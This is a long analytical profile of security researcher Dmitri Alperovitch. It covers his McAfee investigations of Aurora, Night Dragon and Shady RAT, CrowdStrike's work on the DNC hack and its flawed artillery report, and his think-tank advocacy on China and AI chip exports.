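# Dmitri Alperovitch: his career from threat research to CrowdStrike and the Silverado Policy Accelerator

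## How did Dmitri Alperovitch become known for exposing cyber espionage?

Dmitri Alperovitch, born in Moscow in 1980, is an American computer security specialist and author. His family emigrated in 1994, and he earned two degrees from the Georgia Institute of Technology, in 2001 and 2003. He began his career in anti-spam software at CipherTrust and then at Secure Computing, which bought CipherTrust in 2006. When the antivirus company McAfee bought Secure Computing in 2008, he became McAfee's vice president of threat research. There he became known for investigating three hacking campaigns: Operation Aurora (2010), Night Dragon (2011) and Operation Shady RAT (2011). Later in 2011 he co-founded the security company CrowdStrike, where he was chief technology officer until February 2020. He then founded the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a Washington think tank that opened in March 2021. From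 2022 until January 2025 he served on the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents.

His reputation is tied to attribution, which in computer security means working out who carried out an attack and saying so. Attribution is hard because intruders usually work through computers they have rented or hijacked in other countries. Naming a country is also awkward for companies that sell software there.

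### Early life and the fight against spam

Vicky Ward's 2016 profile, *The Russian Expat Leading the Fight to Protect America*, describes Alperovitch's early years largely from his own recollections. His father, Michael, a nuclear physicist, taught him to program before the family owned a computer, so he wrote out algorithms on paper. Michael obtained a Canadian visa in 1994, and a year later the family settled in Chattanooga, where Michael worked for the Tennessee Valley Authority. Father and son started an encryption business while Dmitri was still in high school. Dmitri says he loved the mathematics but saw that anyone who stole the keys could read the data, however good the algorithm. He then studied computer science at Georgia Tech, followed by information security for his master's degree.

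Alperovitch learned something similar about defence from fighting spam. He told Ward that each time he blocked a server sending junk mail, the spammers replaced it with a hundred new ones. The number is surely a figure of speech, but the reasoning is sound enough. If a new server costs the attacker less than finding and blocking it costs the defender, blocking alone will fail, and the defender does better to learn who the attackers are and what they want. So Alperovitch posed as a Russian gangster on forums where spammers discussed their work, and wrote up what he learned.

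The FBI noticed, and in 2005 Alperovitch flew to Pittsburgh to meet Keith Mularski, an agent with no background in internet crime whom the bureau had asked to infiltrate a Russian credit-card theft ring. He taught Mularski how to get into the ring's forum and how to talk there. The operation took two years and led to 56 arrests, according to Ward.

However, Alperovitch did not give up on blocking. At CipherTrust, he had helped invent TrustedSource, which rated email senders by their reputation. McAfee was still using it in 2010 to flag the internet addresses behind Operation Aurora.

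### Operation Aurora and Night Dragon

Google made Aurora public before McAfee did. In *A new approach to China* (2010), Google disclosed on 12 January that it had detected an attack on its systems in mid-December, "originating from China", and that the attackers had stolen intellectual property. It had found similar attacks on at least twenty other large companies. Google believed that a main aim was to read the email of Chinese human rights activists, and that this had mostly failed. The intruders reached two Gmail accounts and saw only subject lines and details such as the date the account was created. Separately, outsiders had been reading the mail of dozens of activists in China, Europe and the United States, most likely by tricking the account holders or infecting their computers rather than by breaking into Google. Later accounts, including Ward's, tend to conflate the two findings.

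Two days later, McAfee explained how the intruders had got in. Several victims had called the company for help, and Alperovitch led its work on the case. His team found that the intruders' code exploited a zero-day, a software flaw that attackers use before its maker has a fix, in Microsoft's Internet Explorer browser. Microsoft confirmed the flaw the same day as McAfee's explanation. McAfee also named the operation "Aurora". Dark Reading's *Attackers Employed IE Zero-Day Against Google, Others* reported that the name came from the directory where the attackers had kept their source code, and that McAfee's researchers believed it was the intruders' own name for the operation.

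Phyllis Schneck, a McAfee executive whom Alperovitch had met when he worked on fighting spam, later described the sequence to a Senate subcommittee (*Statement of Dr. Phyllis Schneck*, 2011). She said the attackers began with spear-phishing, which means sending a deceptive message tailored to one person to get them to open a harmful file or link. They picked people with wide access, such as software developers and network administrators, and made the message look as if an acquaintance had sent it. The link led to a web server in Taiwan. If the target opened it in Internet Explorer 6, hidden code on the page exploited the flaw and downloaded a program without another click.

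McAfee's *More Details on "Operation Aurora"* reported at the time that this program installed a remote access tool (RAT), which lets an intruder control someone else's computer from afar. The RAT started up with the machine and contacted a command-and-control server, which intruders use to send orders to infected machines and collect stolen data. Human operators then took over, gave themselves greater privileges, moved from one machine to the next, and copied out what they wanted. Schneck testified that in many cases this included source code, the human-readable text of a company's software, which an attacker can search for new flaws to use against the company's customers.

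McAfee and Perforce disagreed about whether flaws in Perforce's software had helped the thieves reach the source code. In March 2010 McAfee published a study of the systems companies use to store code, and singled out weaknesses in Perforce's, a popular one. According to CRN's *RSA*, a report on McAfee's conference talk about the study, the company's chief technology officer, George Kurtz, said that such bugs had given the Aurora attackers easy access. Perforce (2010) replied that McAfee had tested a trial version with its security switched off, and had not established that the flaws played any part in the attacks. The objection looks right. Alex Stamos, a security consultant, told CIO that the intruders didn't need to break into the code systems, because they already controlled the computers of engineers who had access. At Google, some 8,000 engineers could reach a single Perforce server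 holding about 600 gigabytes. Kurtz's broader complaint that firms guarded their accounts better than their code still holds.

Estimates of the number of Aurora victims varied. Google reported "at least twenty" besides itself. The security firm iDefense counted at least 33 companies in all, according to Krebs on Security (2010), while *McAfee Says Cyber-attack Details Point to IE Security Vulnerability* (Prince, 2010) listed Google, Adobe and roughly 30 more. Alperovitch later wrote of Google and two dozen others. Each firm relied on its own evidence, and Alperovitch acknowledged the limits of his. When other investigators reported infected PDF files, he told Dark Reading that McAfee had seen no sign of any but had not examined every victim. He also called Aurora the most sophisticated attack he had seen on commercial companies, as opposed to governments.

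Night Dragon, which McAfee revealed in February 2011, was a series of intrusions into oil, energy and petrochemical companies. According to Schneck, the intruders first broke into a company's public web servers by SQL injection, which means typing database commands into a form or address that should accept only ordinary text. From those servers they attacked the internal network. They also sent spear-phishing emails to staff who connected remotely, stole passwords to reach more machines, and finally sought executives' emails and files. They seemed to be after exploration research and financial details of bids for new oil and gas fields. McAfee traced the attacks back to November 2009 and had circumstantial evidence that they began in 2007. None of the methods was new, which would matter in the argument over Alperovitch's next report.

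### Operation Shady RAT

In August 2011, Alperovitch's McAfee white paper *Revealed* described a campaign he had named Operation Shady RAT. Unusually, McAfee had gained access to one of the attackers' command-and-control servers, with logs going back to mid-2006, so it did not have to start from one victim's infected machines and work outwards. According to eWeek's *Huge Shady RAT Cyber-Attack Likely Targeted 'Thousands' More Victims* (2011), he told reporters that McAfee had known of the attacks since 2009 but found the server only in March 2011.

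The infections followed what Alperovitch called standard procedure. A spear-phishing email carried a malicious file, which worked only if the recipient's software lacked the latest fixes. Symantec (2011), a rival antivirus company that analyzed the malware independently, found attachments with names like "2011 project budget.xls". Opening one installed the malware and then displayed a clean spreadsheet, so the recipient noticed little more than a brief freeze.

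The malware next fetched what looked like an ordinary web page. The attackers had hidden encrypted orders in the page's HTML comments, which are notes in the code that a browser does not display. In other versions, they hid the orders in the data of a picture. Company firewalls generally let web pages and pictures through. The attackers could order the malware to download and run another program, sleep for some minutes, or connect to a given address. The connection was the most important because it gave them a hidden command line on the victim's computer, with further commands for sending files in and out.

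The server recorded the internet address of every infected machine that connected to it, and McAfee identified victims by finding who owned the addresses. Many addresses belonged to a company's firewall or gateway, which identified the organisation but not the infected computer. McAfee could not trace others, which might have belonged to employees working at home or travelling. Alperovitch identified 72 victims, 49 of them in the United States. They included thirteen defence contractors, fourteen American federal, state and county government bodies, the United Nations, and five international sports organisations. The shortest infections lasted less than a month, while the longest, at the Olympic committee of an Asian country, continued intermittently for 28 months.

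He also gave a count for each year. These figures add up to 137, far more than 72, because an organisation that stayed infected counts again every year. Sorting his victim list by the date each intrusion began gives a rather different curve:

| Year | Victims in the logs that year | Intrusions that began that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 8 | 8 |
| 2007 | 29 | 22 |
| 2008 | 36 | 18 |
| 2009 | 38 | 21 |
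| 2010 | 17 | 3 |
| 2011 | 9 | 0 |

The server's logs show that the campaign added new victims at a fairly steady rate from 2007 to 2009 and almost none after that. Alperovitch thought the spying had continued. He wrote that security products had begun to detect the malware and that the group had probably moved to new tools and new servers, which these logs did not cover. He also believed there were other servers besides these, and told reporters that the total number of targets was probably in the thousands, an estimate that one server's logs cannot confirm.

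A log entry shows only that something at a certain address contacted the server at a certain time. Alperovitch warned that his records had gaps, so an apparent break in an infection might reflect missing logs rather than a clean-up. Victims could also be misidentified. The first edition listed a South Korean government agency as infected for 27 months, the second-longest intrusion of all. In version 1.1 of *Revealed*, Alperovitch cut the total number of victims to 71 and explained that, after further work with the Korean government, McAfee had concluded that the agency was "most likely not a victim". The actual victim had still not been identified.

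Alperovitch had even less information about what was stolen. The white paper opens by describing an "unprecedented transfer of wealth", in which mostly Western organisations had lost petabytes of government secrets, source code, contracts and oil-field plans. That passage covers all the targeted intrusions of the previous five or six years, not just Shady RAT. For Shady RAT, he did not name any document, or even a type of document, taken from a particular victim.

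Alperovitch inferred who was responsible from the choice of targets. He argued that no one makes money from the files of an Olympic committee or the secretariat of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, so the list "potentially pointed a finger at a state actor". The inference is reasonable, but one piece of his evidence fits badly. He cited interest in the World Anti-Doping Agency around the 2008 Olympics, but his own table dates the start of that intrusion to August 2009, a year after the Games. Even a clear motive can suggest that a government was responsible without showing which one.

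Hiding commands in HTML comments was not unique to one group either. A security blogger described the same technique that month in *Inside an APT Covert Communications Channel* (2011), then removed one suspected group's name from the post's title and added a note that several groups used the technique.

### The dispute over Shady RAT

Symantec published its analysis within two days and was unimpressed by the attackers. They had left traffic statistics publicly accessible on their own server, so anyone who found the site could see who had been connecting to it. McAfee had apparently used the same information. Symantec saw no clear motive in such a varied set of victims. It doubted that the attack was the work of an advanced persistent threat (APT), the industry's term for a skilled group that stays inside a chosen victim's network for a long time, usually to spy. But Symantec conceded that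 "perhaps it didn't need to be advanced in order to succeed".

Eugene Kaspersky, head of the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab, went much further. Congresswoman Mary Bono Mack had written to Alperovitch with questions about the report, and Kaspersky answered them himself in *Shady RAT*, a post on his blog. He called the malware "a lame piece of homebrew code" worth a couple of hundred dollars, and said a government could buy something far better for two or three thousand. He added that most antivirus products already blocked it, and that there was no evidence of what data the intruders had taken, or whether they had taken any. He doubted that a state would have kept the same server for five years and left it running after the press had exposed it, and thought novice criminals were most likely responsible. He accused McAfee of deliberately spreading alarm.

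McAfee replied that its critics were judging the attack by the wrong standard. Infosecurity Magazine, in *You Dirty, Shady RAT*, quoted Schneck as saying that the attack "was only as advanced as it needed to be" and that Kaspersky was confusing an APT with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. Alperovitch had stressed the attack's scope and duration from the start, noting that the same group had been inside dozens of organisations, some for two years. In iTnews' *McAfee says nothing shady about Shady RAT*, he said more bluntly that anyone who saw only an unsophisticated botnet had "no clue", and that the people behind the malware had adapted to each target's defences.

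The critics were right about the quality of the code, but Alperovitch had not claimed otherwise. He wrote in his white paper that the attack was not new and that McAfee's products had detected the malware for years, which contradicts Ward's later statement that the campaign had gone "undetected". The quality of the code was not enough reason for Kaspersky to rule out a government, because spies have no reason to use a zero-day against an office that has not updated Excel. His comparison with a botnet of 4.5 million machines is also weak evidence, because espionage campaigns can be expected to infect few machines. The theory that the attackers were novice criminals does not explain why they targeted Olympic committees and defence contractors.

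Kaspersky and McAfee both oversimplified the question of whether the emails were targeted. Kaspersky described masses of spam, while McAfee's Raj Samani told Infosecurity Magazine that the emails went to chosen individuals. Yet eWeek, reporting on Alperovitch's own press conference, described an automated first stage that sent out thousands of messages blindly. Symantec, which had no interest in helping McAfee, found that the attackers selected organisations and then wrote to people there about subjects likely to interest them. This finding supports McAfee's main claim that the emails were targeted, but it does not rule out a good deal of indiscriminate mailing as well.

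The objection about stolen data is valid. Symantec showed that the malware could send files out, and a group that keeps its access for two years is presumably gaining something from it, but neither point documents an actual theft. Kaspersky was also right that only an investigation inside each organisation could have documented one.

The charge of alarmism is partly right. Alperovitch wrote that he was convinced that every sizeable company with valuable secrets "has been compromised (or will be shortly)", and that the world's 2,000 largest firms either knew it or did not yet know. A list of 72 victims could not prove this, and a firm could not disprove it by finding no intrusion. McAfee sold protection against such attacks, but so did Kaspersky and Symantec. Eugene Kaspersky offered no evidence for his claim that McAfee had knowingly misled people, and John Walker, a British security academic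 who dismissed much of the report as hype, also rejected that accusation.

McAfee's report remains good detective work, though it is presented with a loosely worded sales pitch. Joe Stewart, a malware researcher at Dell SecureWorks, told Dark Reading it was "great that McAfee was able to get access to this data". Few outsiders had seen an espionage campaign from the attackers' side, and this data covered five years and fourteen countries and territories.

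### Intel and the missing country

The word "China" does not appear in the white paper. When reporters asked Alperovitch which state he suspected, he said, "We're not in the business of attribution," according to eWeek.

Five years later he gave Ward a different explanation. He said that while he was writing the report, he was called by Renee James, an executive at Intel, the chipmaker that had recently bought McAfee. He recalled her saying that Intel did a lot of business in China and telling him, "You cannot call out China in this report." He took out the word "China." He told Ward that he felt he was being censored, and the episode hastened his departure to found CrowdStrike with Kurtz.

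James declined to comment to Ward, so the story rests on Alperovitch's word. The published report names no country, which is consistent with his account but equally consistent with McAfee lacking the proof to name one. If his account is accurate, Intel had a particular reason to care about the subject, because CRN had listed it a year earlier among the companies the Aurora hackers attacked.

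## What did he build at CrowdStrike, and did its finding on the Democratic Party hack hold up?

George Kurtz became CrowdStrike's president and chief executive, Alperovitch its chief technology officer, and a third founder, Gregg Marston, its chief financial officer. They announced the company in February 2012 with $26 million from a first investment round led by Warburg Pincus, a private equity firm where Kurtz had been an executive in residence. They had no product to sell yet but had an explanation for why other companies' products kept failing.

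### The founding argument

Kurtz set out that explanation in a launch post (CrowdStrike, 2012). Attackers can easily mass-produce malware, find new flaws to exploit and switch command-and-control servers. But they still need people to explore the network, move from machine to machine, work out which files are valuable and get them out. Kurtz wrote that these people are "creatures of habit" and change their methods slowly.

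Blocking one piece of malware barely hinders an attacker, but a defender who can recognise how a group works forces it to change its habits. The aim was to make stealing data more expensive than the data was worth. Knowing the attacker would also help a company decide which files to guard first. Kurtz compared the industry's interest in malware to studying the gun instead of the person who fired it.

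Alperovitch had reached much the same view while fighting spam. One weakness of this view is that publishing a group's habits also shows the group what to change. Kurtz's favourite evidence was a case he described to Hackett (2015) in *Standing up at the gates of hell*. He said a Chinese group that CrowdStrike called Hurricane Panda had scanned an infected machine, found traces of CrowdStrike's software and fled. This is only one case, and Kurtz was selling the software.

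### Falcon and the animal names

CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, went on sale in 2013. It puts a small program, called a sensor, on each of a customer's computers to record what other programs are doing. *Crowdstrike*, an account by Warburg Pincus, an investor in the company, likens this to a digital video recorder. The sensors send their records to CrowdStrike's central servers, where software and analysts look for suspicious behaviour. This helps when intruders use tools already on the machine, because there may be no malicious file for an antivirus program to recognise.

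Central analysis also lets CrowdStrike use what it learns from an attack on one customer to protect the others. Falcon is quick to install. Hackett reported that one financial firm had it running on a network of 77,000 devices in two hours. By 2020 CrowdStrike was analysing more than 100 billion events a day from over 11 million sensors, according to Warburg Pincus.

Alperovitch devised CrowdStrike's system for naming attackers. Russian groups are bears, Chinese groups pandas and Iranian groups kittens. North Korean groups are named after the chollima, a mythical winged horse, and criminal gangs are spiders. The analyst who discovers a group chooses the first word of its name. Ward explained that "Cozy Bear" came from the letters "coz" in the group's malware, and "Fancy Bear" from "Sofacy", a word in that group's code that reminded an analyst of the Iggy Azalea song "Fancy". The names are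 easy to remember, but anyone who calls a group a bear also repeats CrowdStrike's attribution of it to Russia.

### Sony, China and the argument over speed

In 2014 Sony asked CrowdStrike to investigate a breach of its network. CrowdStrike took two hours to identify North Korea as the attacker, according to Ward, and Sony's executives wanted Alperovitch to announce it immediately. The FBI took another three weeks to confirm the finding.

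Alperovitch thought the delay had damaged the government's credibility. "Yesterday you had no idea. Today you're 100 percent certain," he told Ward. John Carlin, then the Justice Department's head of national security, was proud that the government had taken only 26 days to name North Korea, and said that doing so had shifted attention from Sony's mistakes to the government's response. Phyllis Schneck, Alperovitch's former McAfee colleague, was at the Department of Homeland Security when Ward interviewed her. She said, "Vendors like to be first. Government must be right."

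Schneck's point is strong because a government that accuses another state may go on to punish it. But Alperovitch's complaint is only partly about speed. If people doubted the announcement because it came without warning, the government could have shown them more of its evidence, however long it took to reach a conclusion.

He also wanted the government to act on its accusations. In 2014 a grand jury charged five Chinese military officers with stealing American companies' secrets, but the hacking continued, and Alperovitch went on television to call for a stronger response. In April 2015 President Obama signed an order threatening sanctions. Alperovitch says someone from the White House then phoned to say he should be happy, since he was the one pushing for it.

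That September, shortly before President Xi Jinping's state visit, The Washington Post reported that the United States might use the order. China sent negotiators, and Obama and Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage. A senior State Department official told Ward that Xi had wanted to avoid an embarrassing visit. The threat of sanctions therefore seems to have mattered, but Alperovitch's contribution to it is harder to judge because the evidence is mainly his recollection of the phone call. Ward wrote a year later that Chinese thefts had slowed dramatically, although CrowdStrike had reported more attempts on technology and drug companies within weeks of the agreement.

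### The Democratic National Committee

The FBI warned the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the governing body of the Democratic Party, months before the DNC noticed it had been hacked. In September 2015 an FBI agent told the contractor who ran the DNC's network to look for "the Dukes", another name for Cozy Bear. The FBI contacted him repeatedly over the following months, but he found nothing until 28 April 2016, when he noticed someone opening several users' password vaults.

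The DNC's lawyers called CrowdStrike two days later, according to CrowdStrike (2020). Shawn Henry, a former senior FBI official who led CrowdStrike's investigators, also put the call at the end of April when he testified to the U.S. House intelligence committee in December 2017. Ward, however, dates it to the night of 5 May.

Ward reports that Falcon issued an alert within ten seconds of being installed, after finding malware that was sending data to servers hackers had used against the German parliament in 2015. The code and techniques also resembled those in earlier attacks on the White House and the State Department. Any one of these clues could mislead, because hackers can take over a server or copy someone else's code. Henry told the committee that attribution depends on comparing many attacks, often over several years. That earlier work let CrowdStrike name a suspect in seconds, but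 the new finding therefore depended on the earlier attributions being right.

Alperovitch's team found two groups in the network. Cozy Bear had been there since the summer of 2015. One of its tools was a single line of code for PowerShell, the scripting system built into Windows. The line was stored in a Windows database rather than in an ordinary file, and it fetched more code that ran only in the computer's memory. Fancy Bear had arrived in April 2016. It used a program called X-Agent to run commands, copy files and record keystrokes, and another called X-Tunnel to pass traffic through the network's defences. The group also wiped event logs and changed the dates on files.

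The two groups had broken into the same systems and stolen the same passwords, apparently without knowing about each other. Alperovitch attributed this to rivalry between Russia's intelligence agencies, which rarely share information. That is plausible, but two groups working for different countries might have behaved the same way, so the overlap alone is not evidence that Russia was responsible.

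CrowdStrike watched the network for almost six weeks before removing the intruders. On Friday 10 June the DNC told its staff to leave their laptops in the office, and over the weekend three CrowdStrike employees replaced the software and set up new logins. Alperovitch had expected the DNC to keep quiet, but it wanted publicity, so he and Henry briefed The Washington Post. On 14 June the newspaper linked Fancy Bear to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and Cozy Bear to the FSB, its security service. Alperovitch published the technical details the same day, but he was more cautious than the newspaper. He wrote that Fancy Bear's choice of victims "may indicate affiliation" with the GRU, and he did not assign Cozy Bear to a particular agency.

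A day later a blogger calling himself Guccifer 2.0 posted stolen DNC files and claimed he had carried out the hack alone. Henry's team went back over the evidence and again concluded that the Russians were responsible. At first, Alperovitch thought the Russians were simply angry at being caught. As more documents appeared, he decided they were trying to influence the election.

Alperovitch wanted the government to blame Russia publicly, but his friends in government gave him several reasons why it would not. Some said an accusation so close to the election would look partisan, while others wanted Russia's help in Syria or saw no point in an accusation without a penalty. On 7 October, nearly four months after CrowdStrike's report, the Department of Homeland Security and the director of national intelligence announced that they were "confident" the Russian government had directed the thefts.

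### What later investigations found

The finding that Russian military intelligence hacked the DNC has held up well. The October statement gave the public little evidence, and a longer intelligence assessment in January 2017 left out its classified sources. The Grand Jury for the District of Columbia's *Indictment* (2018), issued that July, gave far more detail. It charged twelve GRU officers, eleven of them over hacking Democrats and releasing the stolen material.

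The grand jury named Sergey Morgachev as the officer whose department developed X-Agent, and Artem Malyshev as one of those who monitored it on Democratic computers. It said the group first broke into the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee (DCCC), which works to elect Democrats to the House of Representatives. On 18 April the officers used X-Agent to capture the password of a DCCC employee who also had access to the DNC's network. By June they had reached about 33 DNC computers.

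The indictment also undermines Guccifer 2.0's story. On the afternoon of 15 June 2016, someone using a GRU-run server in Moscow searched for English phrases including "think twice about" and "company's competence". Less than three hours later, Guccifer 2.0 told CrowdStrike's customers in a first post to "think twice about company's competence".

The evidence of searches on a Moscow server is more valuable than a second opinion on the same malware, because CrowdStrike could not have learned about those searches from the DNC's computers. An indictment is still an accusation, and a trial is unlikely because, as Dark Reading pointed out, the United States and Russia have no extradition agreement. But the charges are specific and fit what CrowdStrike reported two years earlier.

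The Senate Intelligence Committee also examined the underlying intelligence. In April 2020 its Republican chairman, Richard Burr, said it had found "no reason to dispute" the agencies' conclusions. A CIA review released in July 2025 criticised the agencies' high confidence that Putin had wanted to help Donald Trump win, but that criticism concerned Russia's motive, not who broke into the DNC.

The 2018 charges cover only the GRU, so they don't confirm CrowdStrike's finding on Cozy Bear. In April 2021 the White House identified Cozy Bear as part of the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. This is consistent with Alperovitch's published claim that the group worked for Russian intelligence, but not with the more specific link to the FSB that his company made in 2016.

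### What CrowdStrike missed

Henry's testimony became public in 2020 and gave critics a new argument. He told the House committee that on 22 April 2016 Fancy Bear had "staged" DNC data, meaning it had gathered the files to send out. "We just don't have the evidence that says it actually left," he said. CrowdStrike had no sensor on the network that could have recorded the transfer. Henry added that the company had concluded from circumstantial evidence that the data was taken.

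This limited what CrowdStrike knew, but it does not mean there was no hack. According to the grand jury, the officers compressed gigabytes of DNC files on 22 April and later used X-Tunnel to move them to a computer they had leased in Illinois. The matching date is weak confirmation because the FBI had CrowdStrike's analysis, but Henry did not mention finding the Illinois computer.

More awkwardly for CrowdStrike, the grand jury dated the theft of thousands of emails from the DNC's mail server to between 25 May and 1 June, more than three weeks into the company's investigation. WikiLeaks published the emails in July, and the party's chair, Debbie Wasserman Schultz, resigned.

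CrowdStrike says that investigators normally map all of an intruder's access before cutting it off, and Henry acknowledged that the DNC remained vulnerable in the meantime. Waiting makes sense because an intruder who loses one way in can use another, but in this case it gave the GRU time to take the most damaging material. CrowdStrike also says it did not see the theft as it happened, which is hard to reconcile with Ward's description of a team using Falcon to watch the hackers at work.

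The hackers were also more aware of the investigation than Henry believed. He testified that he had no reason to think they knew about it. But according to the grand jury, a GRU officer looked up CrowdStrike and its reports on X-Agent and X-Tunnel on 31 May, and the next day the group tried to erase its traces at the DCCC. After CrowdStrike disabled X-Agent there, the officers spent more than seven hours trying to reconnect. A Linux version of X-Agent remained on the DNC's network until October, although the DNC told Dark Reading that the affected system was in quarantine.

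In September the GRU broke into DNC computers at a cloud provider and copied their contents using the provider's own backup system. Henry described what was apparently the same breach, saying that it began in an area without Falcon and that CrowdStrike detected it when the intruder reached a computer that had the software. But the tools were unfamiliar, and CrowdStrike could not work out who was responsible. This is a serious test of the founding argument, because the GRU had neither given up, as Hurricane Panda supposedly did, nor been slow to change its methods.

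### The server that was never in Ukraine

Another dispute concerned the DNC's computers, which the FBI never took away. James Comey, then the FBI's director, told Congress in January 2017 that the DNC had turned down a request for access, while Henry said he knew of no such refusal. CrowdStrike gave the FBI malware, analysis and images of hard drives, which are complete copies of the disks and standard evidence in these investigations. An Associated Press fact check published as SecurityWeek's *FBI Reviewed Cybersecurity Firm's Evidence in 2016 DNC Election Hack* therefore rejected the claim that the FBI had relied only on CrowdStrike's word.

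By 2019 the missing hardware had become part of a false conspiracy theory. In a phone call on 25 July, President Trump asked Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, to look into CrowdStrike. "The server, they say Ukraine has it," Trump said, according to the White House memo quoted by Fortune (2019). CrowdStrike never took physical possession of any DNC server, and its founders had no connection to Ukraine.

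### The artillery report

CrowdStrike did make a serious error about Ukraine in a report on a different hack. In December 2016 its intelligence chief, Adam Meyers, reported in a post titled *Danger Close* that Fancy Bear had hidden X-Agent in a copy of an Android app for Ukrainian artillery crews. Yaroslav Sherstuk, a Ukrainian officer, had written the original app, which cut the time needed to aim the D-30, a Soviet-designed howitzer, from minutes to under 15 seconds. He said some 9,000 soldiers used it. The infected copy circulated on Ukrainian military forums. It could collect a phone's messages and approximate location, which Meyers said might have helped Russian forces find the guns.

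He supported this by claiming that Ukraine had lost more than 50% of its artillery in two years of war and more than 80% of its D-30s, the highest share of any artillery piece. The full report suggested that the infected app may have contributed to these losses.

Alperovitch used the report to strengthen the case that Russia had hacked the DNC. He argued that the same malware had turned up in both places and that only the Russian military would want to target both Ukrainian gunners and the Democratic Party. He called it "quite chilling" that the group was helping to kill Ukrainian soldiers while interfering in an American election.

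The loss figures came from a blogger in Russian-occupied Crimea, who had taken them from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank that publishes estimates of the world's armed forces. The institute told the US broadcaster Voice of America, for its March 2017 report *Think Tank*, that CrowdStrike had misread its data. The institute had lowered its estimate of Ukraine's D-30s mainly because it had reassessed the numbers and moved some units to the airborne forces. Most of the reduction came before the fighting began in 2014. CrowdStrike had not contacted the institute before publishing, and Sherstuk said it had never contacted him either. Ukraine's defence ministry said its losses were several times smaller and had nothing to do with hacking.

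On 23 March, two days after that report, CrowdStrike revised its own report. VOA's *Cyber Firm Rewrites Part of Disputed Russian Hacking Report* (2017) listed the changes. The company replaced the 80% figure with a new IISS estimate that Ukraine had lost 15% to 20% of its pre-war D-30s in combat, which excludes a naval infantry battalion captured in Crimea. It deleted the comparison with other artillery, the suggestion that the malware may have contributed to the losses, and the link to the blogger. CrowdStrike corrected the original blog post less thoroughly, adding the new estimate at the top but leaving the 50% and 80% figures in the text below.

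The company insisted that its main finding, that Fancy Bear had put malware in the app, was unaffected. That is fair, and the security firm Secureworks later found Sherstuk's email address on a list of the group's targets. But finding malware in a copy of the app does not show how many soldiers installed it, or that anyone fired on them because of it. Even an accurate count of lost guns would not have shown why Ukraine lost them. CrowdStrike could have avoided the worst of the mistake by asking the IISS what its numbers meant.

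Jeffrey Carr, a cyberwarfare consultant, told VOA that people outside Russia had obtained X-Agent's source code, so finding the program did not prove that Fancy Bear had used it. CrowdStrike maintained that only Fancy Bear used it. If Carr was right, the artillery app was much weaker support for the DNC finding than Alperovitch suggested. But the finding did not depend on the app. CrowdStrike had also relied on shared servers and the hackers' methods, and the evidence from the GRU's own computers came later.

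Despite this, the company grew from about two dozen employees when Henry joined in 2012 to about 840 when he testified in 2017. It listed on the Nasdaq in June 2019, and Alperovitch left the following February. The faulty Falcon update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 came four years after he left.

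## Why did he found a think tank, and what has he argued there about China and AI chips?

A year after leaving CrowdStrike, Alperovitch told The Record (2021), a cybersecurity news site, that China's rise was bringing a "new era of great power competition", with military and economic challenges for the United States. He had founded the Silverado Policy Accelerator to make America and the wider West more competitive in that era. The move makes sense after his years at CrowdStrike, where he could identify a hacker within hours but then had to wait for officials to decide whether to punish anyone. A security company that lobbies for tougher policy also invites suspicion that it is trying to win business, as McAfee found in 2011.

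### An accelerator for policy

Alperovitch founded Silverado, a non-profit, with Maureen Hinman, a former US trade official. He told The Record that they had picked three areas in which to "accelerate policy": cybersecurity, trade and industrial security, and the overlap of environmental, ecological and economic security. *Dmitri Alperovitch*, a later biography from his publisher, Hachette Book Group, lists the first area as national security instead of cybersecurity, which is closer to his current work.

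In business, an accelerator is a programme that helps young companies grow quickly. Silverado seems to use the word to mean backing any policy that has a chance of passing. A law requiring companies to report breaches was not among Alperovitch's main priorities in 2021, but he told The Record that "the window is open" for one and that it was worth trying.

He also founded the Alperovitch Institute for Cybersecurity Studies at Johns Hopkins University, according to *Dmitri Alperovitch*, a biography from the Estonian think tank ICDS. He hosts Geopolitics Decanted, a Silverado podcast about the war in Ukraine and rivalry with China and Russia.

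### Ukraine, Taiwan and a second cold war

In December 2021 Alperovitch publicly predicted that Vladimir Putin would invade Ukraine, according to his Foreign Policy Research Institute biography. He cited the scale of Russia's military build-up, a rise in intrusions into Ukrainian networks, and Russian demands that seemed designed for the West to reject. The invasion began on 24 February 2022.

He was right when many analysts still thought Putin was bluffing, though American officials had warned earlier that month that Russia was planning an offensive. He had misread Moscow in 2016, when he at first thought it had leaked Democratic files out of anger at being caught. One correct answer to a yes-or-no question is little reason to trust his other forecasts, particularly about a different country.

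Those forecasts are the subject of *World on the Brink* (2024), which he wrote with the journalist Garrett Graff. They argue that the United States and China are already in a second cold war, and that Taiwan is where it could most easily turn into open war. They therefore want America to convince Beijing that an invasion would do China too much harm to be worth attempting, while winning the longer economic and technological contest.

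These two aims can conflict. To deter an invasion, Washington has to convince Beijing that waiting is better than attacking. If it also convinces Beijing that China will fall further behind every year, it weakens the case for waiting. The comparison with the first cold war is also imperfect, since the United States traded little with the Soviet Union and buys a great deal from China.

### The case for selling China no AI chips

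Alperovitch applied the same outlook to AI on 16 April 2026, when he testified to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. One of the two premises of his *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch* (2026) is that compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, is what limits the United States and China. He reasoned that both countries have talented researchers and money, so "it all comes down to compute."

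He offered two kinds of evidence. The founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, had said that its problem was the embargo on high-end chips, never funding, and that it needed twice the computing power to get the same results as foreign competitors. He also pointed to smuggling. In the biggest case, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer and two others with diverting servers to China in a scheme that allegedly produced about $2.5 billion in sales. Smuggling is the better evidence, because people do not usually risk prison for goods they can easily replace, while a founder has reasons to blame an embargo.

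Alperovitch's second premise is that the first country to reach recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems start to meaningfully speed up their own development, would gain a compounding advantage "that may never be closed." He gave no evidence for this, though much of his argument depends on it. A chip sale is an ordinary commercial risk if a lead in AI lasts only a year or two, but almost any sale is too dangerous if the lead is permanent.

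He concluded from these premises that the government should license no advanced AI chips for China, "period." He then praised the AI Overwatch Act as a framework, which he said would require the government to notify Congress before approving such exports and to verify safeguards against military use. These conditions for selling chips fall well short of the ban he had just asked for.

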